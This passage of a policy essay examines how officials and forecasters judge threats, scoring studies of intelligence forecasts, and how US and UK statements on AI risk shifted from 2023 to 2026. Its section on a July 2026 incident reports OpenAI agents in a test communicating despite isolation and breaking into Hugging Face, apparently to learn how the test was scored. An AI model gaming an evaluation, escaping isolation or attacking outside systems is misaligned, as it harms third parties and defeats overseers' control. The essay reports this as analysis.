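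A programme's openness explains the errors somewhat better. Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, the Soviet Communist Party published its hopes for cybernetics, and Japan advertised its project to the world. Foreigners took all of these claims too seriously. The Soviet germ weapons programme and Aum's laboratories were secret, and outsiders underrated both. Iraq in 2002 is the exception. Analysts overrated its weapons programmes because its earlier secrecy had led them to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of deception.

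Recent shocks seem to matter as well. Americans overrated the threat from Soviet missiles after Sputnik, from terrorists after the Tokyo sarin attack and from Iraq after 11 September. They paid little attention to biological weapons in the decade after giving up their own. This suggests that governments underrate a kind of danger until it surprises them and then overrate it for some years. But the idea comes from these same cases, so they can't be used to test it.

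The historical record only weakly supports what the popular pattern would imply, that Washington overrates Chinese AI and underrates the chance that a company loses control of its own models. American officials have already underrated a Chinese lab once, when DeepSeek's R1 surprised them in January 2025. Loss of control resembles the underrated cases because it has little precedent and the best evidence is inside private companies. It also resembles the overrated ones in one respect, since some of the people who warn about it would gain money or influence if governments believed them.

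## Measurements of how well officials and forecasters judge threats

Historical cases are biased towards famous mistakes. Researchers avoid this bias by recording what officials believe about a long list of questions and scoring every answer, including the unremarkable ones.

### How to score a probability

With hundreds of judgements, researchers can check calibration: about 70% of the statements that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely should be true.

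The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability estimates. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each statement and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose an official gives ten statements a 90% chance each, and six are true. Each true statement scores 0.01 and each false one scores 0.81, so the average is

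(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 ≈ 0.33

If the official had said 60% each time, the score would have been 0.24. Overconfidence made the official's actual score worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have got by answering 50% to everything.

An official can be well calibrated without being able to tell true statements from false ones. For example, an official who gives each of ten statements a 60% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated if six of them are true. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

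### Overconfidence among national security officials

Real officials do about as badly as the hypothetical official. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were studying at four defence colleges, including the US National War College. About three quarters were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians from institutions such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies.

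Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, which produced 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. When officials said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

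Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Being less certain about every answer would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

Officials were overconfident even when they didn't have to give percentages, which was an unfamiliar task. Friedman had some of them answer in the words that American intelligence agencies use, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Officials were even more overconfident about the future than about present facts, though the questions about the future may have been harder. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online were about as overconfident as the officials.

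The survey's main weakness is that officials presumably put less effort into it than into real decisions. It measures their first impressions, before any research or discussion. Those impressions can still matter in a crisis, or when a minister forms an opinion without reading the intelligence.

### The lean towards false positives

Officials were more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. To check that the wording of the questions hadn't caused this, Friedman ran an experiment with pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, half the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two statements can't both be true, so the average answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and exceeded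 100% for 244 of them.

Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false, and that this could contribute to threat inflation. Analysts asked whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, for example, would think first of reasons why it might be. He proposes that they divide their probability among several explanations, as American analysts could have done with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

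But the experiment shows a bias towards whatever statement officials are given, whether or not it is alarming. If asked whether a country had abandoned its weapons programme, they would be too ready to believe it had. The bias also can't inflate a threat that nobody asks about, so it could lead a government to overrate the dangers already on its agenda without helping it notice new ones.

### Two minutes of training

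Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been badly overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better if they had been less certain. These officials scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who hadn't read this.

The training improved officials' judgments considerably for something that took two minutes, but the trained officials would still have done better by answering 50% to every question. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

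Greater caution helps only people who are already overconfident. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident and their reports less useful. An agency should therefore measure its analysts' errors before trying to correct them.

### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made in intelligence reports between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

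The analysts' forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, and 94% were on the right side of 50%. Their main fault was underconfidence. Changing every 75% to 90% and every 25% to 10% would have improved their calibration. The analysts were most underconfident about the harder questions and those that mattered most to policymakers.

| | Friedman | Mandel and Barnes |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the judgements | 1,894 officials with many different jobs | 15 specialist analysts |
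| Who chose the questions | The researcher | Mostly the analysts and their managers |
| Subject | World affairs, mainly present facts | Events in the analysts' own regions, mostly within a year |
| Preparation | A quick survey with no looking things up | Research, consultation and a manager's review |
| Average Brier score | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Main error | Overconfidence | Underconfidence |

Expertise probably explains part of the gap. A specialist on Egypt with a week to research Egyptian politics should be more accurate than a naval officer with a minute to think about Boko Haram. The difference between facts and forecasts can't explain the gap, because Friedman's officials did worse on forecasts than on facts.

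**Review by colleagues.** The Canadian analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, who had the final say. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) say they think this accountability helped. A forecasting tournament with 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, described in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, also supports this view. Participants did better if they had trained in probability or worked in teams that discussed their reasons. Review may also explain why the Canadians erred towards caution, since a manager is more likely to challenge a bold claim than a timid one.

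However, review doesn't always prevent overconfidence. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, which several agencies review before publication. The early judgements were quite overconfident, but later ones were better.

**Selection of questions.** Analysts who choose what to predict can avoid the hardest questions without meaning to. Tetlock and Mellers note that more than half of the Canadian forecasts had nearly perfect scores of 0 or 0.01. They compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, which hardly changes. Experts also rated the questions' difficulty after the events, so hindsight may have affected their ratings.

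Easy questions can't fully explain this accuracy, though. If half the forecasts scored almost zero, the other half must have averaged about 0.15, which is still much better than answering 50% every time. Mandel and Barnes had left out forecasts with unclear outcomes, but including them worsened the average score only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 more forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. It again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

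Expertise and easier questions probably account for most of the gap in accuracy, while managers' review probably made the analysts cautious. A direct test would give both groups the same questions, with and without that review.

### Forecasts of military technology

Armed forces also have to judge which weapons will exist in twenty or thirty years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, taken from works of the 1990s, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, any country had built and tested the complete system, someone was selling it, or an army was using it, even experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true.

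The forecasts did well by each of three scoring rules:

- The average mark was 0.76.
- 81% of the forecasts were at least half true.
- 89% pointed to research that had made progress and that people were still pursuing.

The last rule is very generous, because a weapon can look promising for decades without ever working. Even the first rule is easier to meet than it seems. It counted a military forecast as a success even if the weapon arrived ten years early, which could have been a disastrous surprise for an army that wasn't ready. Kott and Perconti mention earlier research that used a stricter rule, under which a technology predicted for twenty years ahead had to arrive within about six years of that date. Only 14% of the long-term technology forecasts in that research succeeded.

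The average of 0.76 also doesn't measure calibration, because Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' qualifications, changing "might be possible if research succeeds" to "will be available". A larger gap, which they acknowledge, is that they didn't count important technologies that nobody had predicted. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Both men worked for the US Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are worth paying for.

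Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technology such as vehicles and guns. Part of this gap arises because the list included pairs of contradictory forecasts, so at least one in each pair had to be wrong. In the worst category, weapons for targets in direct view, one forecast was that lasers on aircraft would shoot down other aircraft, and another was that there would be no laser weapons on aircraft or vehicles. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in a similar way.

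Older evidence shows a similar pattern. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that two futurists had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, compared with about 80% of those on computers and communications. One possible reason is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend that trend.

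Officials can know that a weapon will exist without knowing what it will do in a war. Connable (2026) argues in *Betting on blue* that NATO lacks adequate evidence for forecasting land warfare, and therefore for deciding what to buy.

### Judging a threat and paying to prevent it

Governments can judge a threat correctly and still do too little about it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American disaster spending with election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation. The researchers estimated that $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), preparation accounted for only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010.

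Bad estimates of the danger can hardly explain this. If $1 of preparation saves $15, an official who thinks disasters are ten times rarer than they are would still expect it to save $1.50. Floods and hurricanes also have long records, so few officials could have been that wrong. Politicians more likely spent money where voters would notice it. The $15 is an average for natural disasters, though, and the return would fall once the government had paid for the best projects.

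Voters may be easier to persuade than these results suggest. The research that WashU described found that people oppose spending on preparation mainly because they don't know its benefits, not because they have never lived through a disaster.

*Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October in which most US voters said that the administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster that the government should do more. Healy and Malhotra looked instead at how people voted, and a politician who prevents an AI disaster may get as little credit as one who strengthens a flood wall.

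### What officials and legislators think about AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected local officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and another 500 in 2023, after it. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans, from 43% to 68%.

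The officials' expectations about the year 2100 probably weren't very firm, since they changed so much in twelve months. The officials seemed aware of this, as 52% said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers. The officials worked for counties, cities and townships, so they have no responsibility for national defence and may think differently from people at the Pentagon. They also answered before AI systems could do most of what now worries the NSA.

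More recent evidence about national legislators comes from their own statements. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators (42% of the Senate) and 120 representatives (28% of the House) in the next Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. Anthropic's Claude graded the legislators first, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of the House members'. In Britain, more than 70 members of the Commons and Lords signed a letter supporting a ban on superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

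Such counts miss legislators who are worried but have said nothing, and include some who may only be repeating what their voters want to hear. Neither the counts nor the local survey can show whether anyone is underestimating the threat from AI. Testing that would require officials to give probabilities for events whose outcomes will be known within a few years, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that cuts off a city's electricity before 2030.

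### Threats without a track record

Forecasters outside government have answered some questions like that. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. The groups' Brier scores on that question were about 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

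The forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as those machines actually captured. So the tournament provides evidence of a specific mistake about AI rather than a general reluctance to expect change. The AI questions were also closely related, so one surprise about language models could have made several forecasts wrong at once.

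Experts may have made a similar mistake more recently. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by 2040 would have meant only about 6% in the first year. One early success doesn't show that the 60% was wrong, but it is what we would expect if experts were still underestimating the speed of AI progress.

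Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to score than forecasts of its dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and that accuracy on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. The 2022 tournament supports this concern. Forecasters who did well on the first 38 questions were as worried about human extinction as those who did badly.

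People usually become well calibrated through practice and quick feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* gives the example of weather forecasters, who soon find out whether it rained. It also notes that a group of practised forecasters seems to have outperformed infectious disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19. An official who estimates the chance of losing control of an AI system gets no such feedback, and may have no later chance to correct a mistake.

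The Brier score is also poor at detecting errors about rare disasters. Suppose a government gives each of many threats a 2% chance when the true figure is 6%. It will score 0.0580 on average, while a government that says 6% will score 0.0564. The scores barely differ, although the first government has underrated every threat threefold and may decide to prevent none of them. Tetlock and Mellers also object that a missed catastrophe worsens the score no more than a false alarm of the same size. An analyst could therefore miss a world war and still have an excellent score if they made no other mistakes.

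These measurements don't justify automatically raising official estimates of new threats. Friedman advises treating something that seems unlikely as closer to a 40% chance than a 10% one. That makes sense for questions like his, where statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. It doesn't make sense for catastrophes, because a government that listed 50 unlikely ones would have to expect 20 of them. If an estimate was carefully researched and reviewed, the Canadian results suggest making it more extreme, which would mean lowering a low one. The case for correcting official expectations of how fast AI will improve is stronger, because skilled forecasters have recently underestimated its progress.

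## How governments' stated view of AI risk has changed since 2023

Outsiders can check which dangers governments named in public and when, but not what officials privately believe about AI. The public documents have different authors and readers, so a danger may be missing from one only because it belonged elsewhere.

### From Bletchley to the AI Action Plan

Britain's National Risk Register is a public list of emergencies that the government plans for. In the August 2023 edition, the government gave each emergency a likelihood, such as 5–25% for a pandemic. It put AI among the long-term "chronic" risks, which got no likelihood, and the only dangers of AI it mentioned were misinformation and a possible loss of economic competitiveness. In July 2025 it moved the chronic risks to a separate document, where AI was one of 26. Because the government hasn't published a probability for AI, nobody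 outside it can tell whether it is underrating the risk.

Three months after the 2023 register, the UK government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to a much more strongly worded statement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentions disinformation. It names no rival state, which would have been awkward with both the United States and China taking part. Only about 180 of its roughly 1,100 words deal with these frontier risks. The rest covers AI's benefits, everyday harms such as bias, and plans to cooperate.

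Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the summit. The British institute was supposed to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek. The Fortune journalist David Meyer (2025) writes that these ranged from misinformation and bias to chemical and biological weapons and loss of control of a superintelligent AI.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, but not loss of control. It says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reports that earlier that week Britain had refused to sign a statement on open and ethical AI at a summit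 in Paris because the statement lacked "practical clarity".

The institute kept working on loss of control, although the announcement no longer mentioned it. Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain must not ignore them. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

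The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and look for backdoors in foreign models. Officials who considered loss of control speculative could easily leave it out of the "demonstrable" risks.

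The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It described a race for global dominance but also proposed safety measures. The White House wanted CAISI to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it wanted companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. It also called for research into how models work and how to control them, partly because the armed forces can't rely on a system that nobody understands. But it told the government's standards body to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

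### What US intelligence agencies wrote each year

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, publishes an annual assessment of threats to the country. Because the assessment's readers and purpose stay the same, it is the best single record of how the official American view of AI risk has changed.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) covered AI and biotechnology together in a section on disruptive technology. The agencies warned of deepfakes, AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. They also expected governments to use generative AI to repress their critics abroad. The section did not mention losing control of AI.

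A year later, under President Trump, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) had no section on AI. The agencies organised the assessment by foreign adversary, which left no obvious place for a danger from an American company's own model. AI appeared mainly as a tool of China and Russia. The agencies thought the Chinese army probably planned to use language models to create fake news and support attacks on networks, and that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and counter drones.

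ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers AI under its own heading, directly after the chapter on threats to the American homeland. About 140 of the roughly 370 words on AI concern competition with other countries, mainly China. About 40 concern human control, which the agencies had not raised in the 2024 section on AI. They called it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", but they didn't mention AI in their sections on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

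Disinformation disappeared as a major theme. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that intelligence chiefs had talked a good deal about AI and election interference at the 2024 hearing. Over the following two years, the Trump administration and its party dismantled government efforts against misinformation, and this political change explains the omission better than any change in the threat.

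The table shows which dangers from AI each text names.

| Text | Rival states | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes, as biotechnology | Yes | Yes |
| ODNI, February 2024 | China and Russia | AI-made viruses | No, but chemical weapons | No | Yes |
| UK government, February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No, but in Kyle's letter | No |
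| ODNI, March 2025 | China and Russia | Briefly | No | No | Yes |
| CAISI's new mission, June 2025 | Foreign models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mainly China | Yes | Yes | As a research problem | Mostly removed |
| ODNI, March 2026 | Mainly China | In a clause | No | Two sentences | No |
| Five Eyes warning, June 2026 | No | The whole text | No | No | No |

Cyberattack gained the most prominence in governments' statements about AI risk, going from one item on a list at the Bletchley summit to the entire subject of a joint warning, while disinformation lost the most. The bodies that test models kept biological weapons on their lists of risks, but the subject never became prominent in intelligence assessments. Loss of control was almost absent from the main government texts in 2025. It returned in March 2026, before the events that most obviously alarmed officials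 that year.

### Mythos and the Five Eyes warning

The 2026 assessment used information available up to 14 March. A review in The National Interest (2026), published on 6 April, praised its analysis of the cyber landscape but criticized its hedging about specific ongoing attacks. The same week, Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos from the public.

Companies had warned about their own models before, and sceptics could dismiss those warnings as advertising. This warning was harder to dismiss because Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, although it also got a great deal of publicity. Officials could also check the claim, because the AI Security Institute and the NSA had access to the model.

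The White House planned to sign its order on testing frontier models on 21 May, about six weeks after the announcement, but Trump signed the final version eight weeks after the announcement. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued their joint warning on 22 June, eleven weeks after the announcement.

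In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six officials told business leaders that frontier models would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They said AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so companies needed to install security updates faster, replace unsupported software and rehearse their response to a breach. The agencies acknowledged that they had given this advice before, but said it was now more urgent.

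The Five Eyes agencies named no company or model, but New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) cites frontier AI's ability to find and exploit flaws "at unprecedented speed and scale". Anthropic had said Mythos could do this. In April 2024 the same agencies had published joint advice on AI that was mostly about protecting AI systems from hackers, but by June 2026 they were worried about attacks by AI.

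Mythos was probably the main cause of this change, though not the only one. Other labs' models were improving at hacking too, and the director of national intelligence had already raised the problem in March. The Five Eyes warning also came ten days after the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's next models, when AI and hacking were already in the news.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

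In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. This was a different danger from that of Mythos, which was alarming because of what people might do with it. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

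Governments were slower to respond publicly to the break-in than they had been to Mythos. Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a federal AI task force in October, about three months after the break-in, though there is little public evidence that it was the reason. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. The White House's private framework for reviewing models was finished at the start of August, but officials had set that deadline in June, so the break-in can't explain it.

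This difference may be partly because every government already has an agency that works to stop hackers and can tell companies to update their software, while few have one responsible for stopping a company's own AI agents from misbehaving. A lawsuit treats the break-in as one company's negligence, which may be right but is little help in predicting whether the next lab's agents would do the same.

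### Comparing official warnings with technical ones

At the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments acknowledged that AI could cause a catastrophe, less than six months after researchers and executives published their statement on extinction risk. The evidence was still thin, since the models of that year were poor at hacking and could not work alone for long.

In 2025 governments were more selective about which AI risks they discussed. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts wrote for the governments that met at Bletchley, appeared that January. It covered misuse, accidents, loss of control and harm to jobs and privacy. Kyle cited it in his letter on loss of control. In March, American intelligence agencies' yearly assessment discussed AI almost entirely as something that rivals used. The assessment is about foreign threats, so its omission of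 other dangers is only weak evidence that the agencies were unaware of them, but no other yearly American report covered those dangers for the same readers.

The US government kept pace with the labs in recognizing the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help amateurs make them. OpenAI took similar precautions in July, and the US government's AI Action Plan identified the same risk a few days later.

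Official warnings about hacking with AI came late. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to extort data from at least 17 organisations. In November it reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about 30 targets. In December Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. Yet in March 2026 the American intelligence agencies wrote about Chinese hackers without mentioning AI.

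In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a chance of roughly 25–35%. The Hugging Face break-in, five months before 2027, arguably proved the forecast wrong, depending on what counts as advanced. One miss doesn't show that the centre is badly calibrated, but participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also underestimated AI progress.

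### The case for restraint in 2025

Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". His critics took this as proof that Washington had stopped worrying about AI. A more charitable explanation is that the administration had weighed the risks of AI and thought falling behind China was a greater risk.

DeepSeek had just released R1, which suggested that Chinese labs were only months behind. Strict rules would have slowed American companies but not Chinese ones. If China then took the lead, the world's most capable models would come from labs that American officials could neither inspect nor restrain. The evidence of serious harm was also weak at the time. Officials could reasonably prefer to wait, since they would know more in a year and could still act then.

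The details of American policy partly support this account. If the danger never appeared, a licensing system could make the United States lose its lead for no benefit, while testing models would be only a small burden. A government that thought the danger was real but unlikely should therefore have rejected licences and kept the tests, which is roughly what the administration did.

But competition with China gave officials no reason to cut staff at CISA, which helps defend against Chinese hackers, or to remove references to misinformation from official guidance. It also became a weaker argument for restraint during 2025, because once a Chinese state group had used an American model to spy on foreign targets, better safeguards on American models were part of competing with China. Restraint was defensible in February, but by December officials needed a new reason for it, and they don't seem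 to have published one.

### Whether security agencies widened or narrowed the concern

One reading of these changes is that security agencies made governments take AI risk seriously. The Trump administration had little patience for academics and regulators who talked about safety, but it listened when the NSA's own specialists could see what a model did. Sixteen months after Vance's speech, the president signed an order for classified tests of frontier models, which a university report probably would not have prompted.

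The other reading is that the agencies narrowed AI risk to the threats that fit their mission. The June 2026 order measures a model only by its hacking ability, and the Five Eyes warning is entirely about cyberattacks. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute, objecting that the government was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the models' own weaknesses could make the country less safe.

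The timing counts against the strongest version of this second reading, because elected politicians removed bias and disinformation from the agenda in 2025, well before the agencies took the leading role. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British institute, also said it had focused on security "from the start". And if agencies simply picked the threats that suited them, American intelligence agencies should have emphasized the link between AI and biological weapons, which is within their mission. Instead they left AI out of the section on biological weapons and added a warning about human control, which no spy agency is responsible for.

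A simpler explanation is that hacking came first because it is the easiest danger to demonstrate. An attack on a test computer either works or fails, and nobody gets hurt. Researchers can't safely test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, and they disagree about what a test for loss of control would look like. Officials who insist on "demonstrable" risks will therefore recognize the danger of cyberattacks before the other dangers, whatever agency they work for.

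Both readings are partly right about 2026. The agencies gave AI risk a place in government that it hadn't had in 2025, but they focused mostly on cyberattacks. Some members of Congress wanted to cover more risks. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have had officials describe models' autonomy, their capacity for strategic deception and their ability to build more powerful AI, as well as their usefulness for hacking and weapons. The first reading will look better if the NSA's classified tests come to include such things, and the second will look better if the tests still measure only hacking after what happened at Hugging Face.

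### Why officials may believe something else

On 18 March 2026, ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard (2026), told senators in a written statement that AI would probably accelerate cyberattacks, although the section on cyberattacks in ODNI's published assessment did not discuss AI. She cited the extortion case from August 2025 and referred to machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The agencies plainly knew about both dangers, so what their assessment left out is poor evidence of what they believed.

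Many agencies also negotiate the assessment's wording, and wording that all of them can accept tends to be cautious. Gabbard told the senators that the assessment followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, which gives the agencies a reason to say most about the subjects the president cares about. In 2025 and 2026, those were borders, drugs and China. Officials may also overstate risks. The Five Eyes agencies wanted executives to spend money on security, and "months" is more likely to persuade them than a careful range of dates.

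Agencies keep some of what they know secret because it would help an enemy. An agency that uses AI to break into foreign networks can't explain in detail how well AI does this. In their 2026 assessment, the American agencies discussed the danger to encryption only in relation to quantum computing. If the NSA already suspected the threat from AI that VandeHei reported in December, it would have had good reason to keep that secret.

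Politicians have their own reasons to sound more or less worried than they are. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in Britain won't dwell on extinction when announcing a deal with one, and Kyle's press release partly announced such a deal. That incentive didn't apply to his letter to the committee. Budgets, hiring and test results would be better evidence of what officials believe, because acting on a belief takes more money and effort than writing about it, but governments publish much less about them.
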